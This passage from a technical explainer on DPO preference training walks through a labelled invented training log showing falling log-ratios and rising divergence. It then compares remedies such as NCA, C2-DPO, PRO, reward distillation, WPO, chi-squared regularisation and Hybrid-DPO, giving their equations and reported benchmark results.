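The following invented log is for a run at β = 0.1 on the dataset in the table above, with one label per pair. The loss, accuracy, margin, log-ratios and weights are averages over recent training batches.

| Step | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Margin | Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Weight below 0.01 (% of pairs) | KL on fresh samples | Accuracy on fresh pairs (%) |
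|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 250 | 0.61 | 66 | 0.4 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 58 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 77 | 1.1 | −4 | −15 | 1 | 9 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 86 | 2.4 | −22 | −46 | 16 | 24 | 55 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 92 | 4.0 | −58 | −98 | 42 | 52 | 51 |

The two log-ratios are a reason to doubt the last checkpoint, even though it looks best on loss, accuracy and margin. Both fall at every checkpoint after step 250, and the margin grows only because the rejected one falls faster. By step 2,000, their average is −78. Log-ratios of 20 and −20 would have given the same margin and loss, so neither metric shows this drop.

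The preferred responses are now e⁵⁸ times less likely than at the start, or about 21% less likely per token. This is unlikely to be a harmless shift towards equally good responses that the reference model might have written, because fresh samples from the policy have an average log-ratio of 52. The policy now writes text that the reference model would almost never produce. To offset the divergence penalty, the average reward would have to be 5.2 higher, which corresponds to judges choosing the new responses about 99.5% of the time. If judges choose the new responses 70% of the time, the policy does worse on the penalised objective than the untrained model.

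More training on the same pairs won't fix the run, since 42% of them have almost no effect on the gradient. The 92% accuracy measures how well the model fits its training pairs, but on the model's own responses the implicit reward is no more accurate than chance.

The developer should go back to step 500 or earlier, compare that checkpoint's responses with the starting model's, and look for the cause. The table of reference log-probabilities suggests poor coverage, and the margins keep growing because each pair has only one label. A short rerun with a loss that holds the level of the log-ratios steady can separate the causes further. If the preferred log-ratio then stays near zero but the divergence on fresh samples still climbs, the policy is moving probability between responses that are absent from the data, and the developer needs data with better coverage.

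### Matching remedies to causes

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Both log-ratios fall while the margin grows | The loss doesn't fix their level | A likelihood term, NCA, C2-DPO, PRO |
| Margins keep growing on pairs with one label | The target for the margin is infinite | Reward distillation, IPO |
| The dataset's responses are unlikely per token, and KL on fresh samples is high | Poor coverage | Fine-tuning the reference model first, fresh pairs, a KL penalty on fresh samples, WPO, χ² regularisation |
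| The reference model strongly favours many rejected responses | Gradient weights fade too early | Hybrid-DPO |

None of these remedies recovers the true reward's per-prompt constant from pairs alone, because the constant affects neither the labels nor the reference model. The methods in the first row set the level of the log-ratios, not of the true reward, and they set it by assumption.

### Holding the level of the log-ratios

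**A likelihood term.** The simplest remedy adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y_w|x)

The gradient of the added term doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so it keeps raising the probability of the preferred response after DPO's own gradient has almost vanished. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested five values of λ on a supervised checkpoint of Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The best value, 0.03, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the unadjusted rate at 21.9%.

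At λ = 0.5, the added term was about as large as the initial DPO loss of 0.69. The log-probability must therefore have been averaged over tokens, since the total for a long response would be in the hundreds. Developers who use the total need a far smaller λ. The term adds negligible computation, but it also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, which can make the model worse if it already writes better ones.

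**NCA.** Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen, He and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares each implicit reward with zero as well as favouring the preferred response. Writing r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, its loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(r_w) − ½ · log σ(−r_w) − ½ · log σ(−r_l)

The sum of the NCA loss terms in r_w is lowest at r_w = log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the preferred response has a finite, positive target, equal to a log-ratio of 6.9 at β = 0.1. The rejected response's reward has no lower limit, although the gradient pushing it down weakens as it falls. NCA takes no more compute than DPO, but its target of log 2 is the same for every preferred response, however good.

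**C2-DPO.** Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, proposed a method that they later renamed C2-DPO. It penalises the common shift directly:

L = L_DPO + λ · (log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] + log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])²

Suppose β = 1, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one, and judges choose the preferred response 10 times out of 11. The DPO loss is then lowest when the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, as do 0.004 and 0.0002. If the two log-ratios must also add to zero, the only solution is 0.063 and 0.0032.

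The experiments used λ = 0.0002. For a pair with the average log-ratios from the last row of the invented log, the penalty would be 4.9, compared with a DPO loss of 0.20. At step 500, the penalty would be 0.07.

Another version keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant instead. The preferred response can then gain only as much probability as the rejected one loses, which is almost nothing if the rejected response started out much less likely. The logarithmic version did better when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared responses to UltraFeedback prompts. It also scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations.

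The constraint takes almost no compute, but it can be wrong. In the example with four responses, A is better than C, but B is much better than both. The optimal policy makes A and C less likely, with implicit rewards of −0.33 and −1.33. C2-DPO's constraint would set these rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, raising the probability of A. Asadi and colleagues themselves observed that the best models usually came from raising the probability of some responses absent from the data.

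**PRO.** Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) restores a part of the penalty that DPO leaves out. It rests on Guo and colleagues' decomposition of the DPO loss, which follows from the gradient. If judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − p, which can be split into two parts:

σ(m) − p = [σ(m) − ½] − [p − ½]

Only the second bracket depends on the labels. Averaging over pairs of responses gives a loss with the same gradient as DPO's:

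L = −β · E[s(y) · log π(y|x)] + ½ · E[KL(½ ‖ σ(m))]

Here s(y) is the probability that y beats a randomly drawn response, minus ½. The KL term measures the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(m). It is zero when the two responses have the same log-ratio. Because it doesn't require labels, it could be applied to any responses during training.

Computing it over all possible responses is infeasible. PRO therefore treats every unlabelled response to a prompt as one "hyper response" H, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled responses. For a single pair, the loss becomes

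L = −log σ(r_w − r_l) − ½ · Σ [log σ(r_y − r_H) + log σ(r_H − r_y)]

The sum runs over the two labelled responses, and r_H is the implicit reward of H. The added terms act like a tie between each labelled response and everything else.

In the four-response example, with β = 1 and one label preferring B to A, this loss is minimized only when A has probability 0.22, B has 0.60, and C and D together have 0.19. DPO would allow C to have a probability of 0.9 or more. PRO rules that out, but it doesn't determine how the 0.19 is split between C and D.

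For real text, H has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both models, and Guo and colleagues set r_H to 0 in all their reported runs. With a single label, the loss is then lowest at implicit rewards of 0.76 and −0.76, or log-ratios of 7.6 and −7.6 at β = 0.1. The method's main weakness is that the loss doesn't depend on how the policy divides the probability in H, which is nearly all of it. Guo and colleagues reply that most unlabelled responses start out so unlikely that moderate increases in their probability do little harm. That is reasonable for a single response, but small increases across very many similar responses can add up.

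The comparison used a supervised checkpoint of Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback and took each method's best result over a range of β values.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |

The implicit rewards of preferred responses rose and then steadily declined under DPO, but stayed positive under NCA and PRO. PRO takes about as much computation as DPO. Its general form adds a weight α on the penalty, and tuning α can be important. When Guo and colleagues labeled each response separately as good or bad and discarded 99% of the good ones, PRO's win rate was 5.6% at α = 2.5 and 57.2% at α = 17.5. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't fix the run.

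### Giving the margin a finite target

IPO gives every pair the same finite target, while the reward distillation of Fisch and colleagues gives each pair its own. It first trains an explicit reward model r on the preference data and then fits the policy to that model's reward gaps:

L = (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β · log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β · log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])²

If the reward model's scores for two responses differ by 1.2, their log-ratios should differ by 12 at β = 0.1, and the loss rises if the log-ratios move further apart. The pairs need no preference labels, so developers can add as many as they like. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every response, the best-fitting policy also maximises the penalised objective for that reward model, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

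Adding the same amount to both responses' implicit rewards still leaves the loss unchanged, so distillation on a few pairs doesn't keep their overall level from drifting. Another version adds γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π). Apart from a constant, this KL is the negative average log-probability that the policy gives to the reference model's samples, so it works like a likelihood term on those samples. Fisch and colleagues call this version pessimistic because it is equivalent to preparing for the worst case among reward models that fit the target about equally well.

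"Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation" compared distillation with DPO and IPO on summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the data, and training sets were then selected in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. One version of distillation used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. Distillation, particularly the pessimistic kind, did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

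Distillation requires an extra training run for the reward model and one scoring pass over the pairs, but no sampling during policy training. The reward model's errors carry over to the policy. The policy does not learn which prompts received good responses, because the loss uses only the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair.

### Improving coverage

Developers can fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, which makes those responses more likely when DPO begins. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, this step improved the results of DPO. It requires one supervised run, and it can make the model worse if the responses are poor. It also changes π_ref, so implicit rewards computed before this step aren't comparable with those computed after it.

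Fresh on-policy pairs address the problem more directly, and Lanchantin and colleagues got large gains from them. But the pairs must be generated and labeled throughout training, and Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it.

**A KL penalty on fresh samples.** Song and colleagues' method, Hybrid Preference Optimization, needs fresh responses but no new labels. Each update combines the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs with a penalty on newly sampled responses:

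L = L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The gradient of the penalty is the average of log(π/π_ref) · ∇ log π over the fresh samples, so a sample with a log-ratio of 50 is pushed down ten times as hard as one with a log-ratio of 5. The penalty acts on the same responses that PRO combines into a single hyper response.

The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. Suppose a policy moves 5% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ and scales all its other probabilities down by the same factor. KL(π_ref ‖ π), which Fisch and colleagues use, rises by only 0.05, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) rises by 9.8. The response would make up 5% of the policy's samples but almost never appear in samples from the reference model.

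In Song and colleagues' summarisation runs, this penalty reduced the divergence and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger one. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, updating only the last four layers. DPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% but lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method, which adds the penalty to DPO, reached 30.7% and 8.09. The hybrid method requires constant sampling but not the reward model and value network that PPO needs. PPO still had higher win rates on the summaries.

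*WPO* (2024) keeps the stored pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each response, and treats this weight as a constant when computing gradients. In the example where the model's own 50-token responses have log-probabilities of about −50 and the human-written response has −200, a pair of the model's own responses has a weight of e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.135. Replacing one of them with the human-written response reduces the weight to 0.007, about a twentieth as much.

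*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weight isn't a proper correction for off-policy data. A proper correction would divide the current policy's probability of a response by its probability under the policy that produced it, and WPO leaves out the denominator. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments. It requires little extra computation, but it can't add coverage, and it reduces the influence of unfamiliar responses, including good ones that the model could have learned from.

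**χ² regularisation.** Huang and colleagues (2024) added a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. In the DPO loss, this replaces each log-ratio, log z, with log z + z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. If β = 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its original probability, DPO reaches a margin of 1 when the preferred response has become about 22,000 times as likely. With the added term, the preferred response only has to become 8.8 times as likely, so an overrated response gains far less probability.

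Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty alone cannot achieve this. The added term requires almost no extra computation, but it also reduces what the policy gains from correct rewards. It does little to stop log-ratios from falling, because when both ratios are far below 1, z is almost zero and the loss behaves like DPO's.

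### When the reference model opposes the label

Yuan, Yu and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO and Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization are both abbreviated to HyPO, but they have little in common. Hybrid-DPO uses no fresh samples. It changes how the loss treats pairs in which the reference model favours the rejected response. If Δ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, DPO's margin is β · (Δ_π − Δ_ref). Hybrid-DPO uses

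β · (Δ_π − max(0, Δ_ref))

Hybrid-DPO uses the same loss as DPO when the reference model favours the preferred response, and otherwise treats the reference model as neutral. In the paper's example of premature satisfaction, DPO's gradient weight has fallen to 0.12 even though the policy does not yet favour the preferred response. Hybrid-DPO's weight is still 0.73 at that point, so training continues to move the policy towards the preferred response until the policy favours it.

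With the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint, data and settings, the change raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 24.3% to 28.8%, a larger gain than the likelihood term produced. The policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs, up from 55.9%. Yuan, Yu and colleagues also report an average relative gain of 41% over DPO across several models, but those runs used a better reference model and added a constant that the margin had to exceed. The complete recipe raised the Llama-3-8B base model's win rate to 34.7%, so the change to the loss accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained.

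Hybrid-DPO takes about as long to run as DPO, but it discards information when the reference model is right and the label is wrong. Yuan, Yu and colleagues warn that it may then amplify the noise. It can also move the policy away from the RLHF optimum when the labels are correct. When 73% of judges prefer D to B in the four-response example, Hybrid-DPO at β = 1 would make D 2.7 times as likely as B, whereas the optimal policy still produces B far more often than D.

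It also changes the meaning of the log-ratio. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 47 and Hybrid-DPO fits a margin of 1 at β = 0.1. The policy then favours the preferred response by 10, so the two log-ratios differ by 57. The usual implicit reward calculation multiplies that difference by β, which gives a margin of 5.7 instead of 1.
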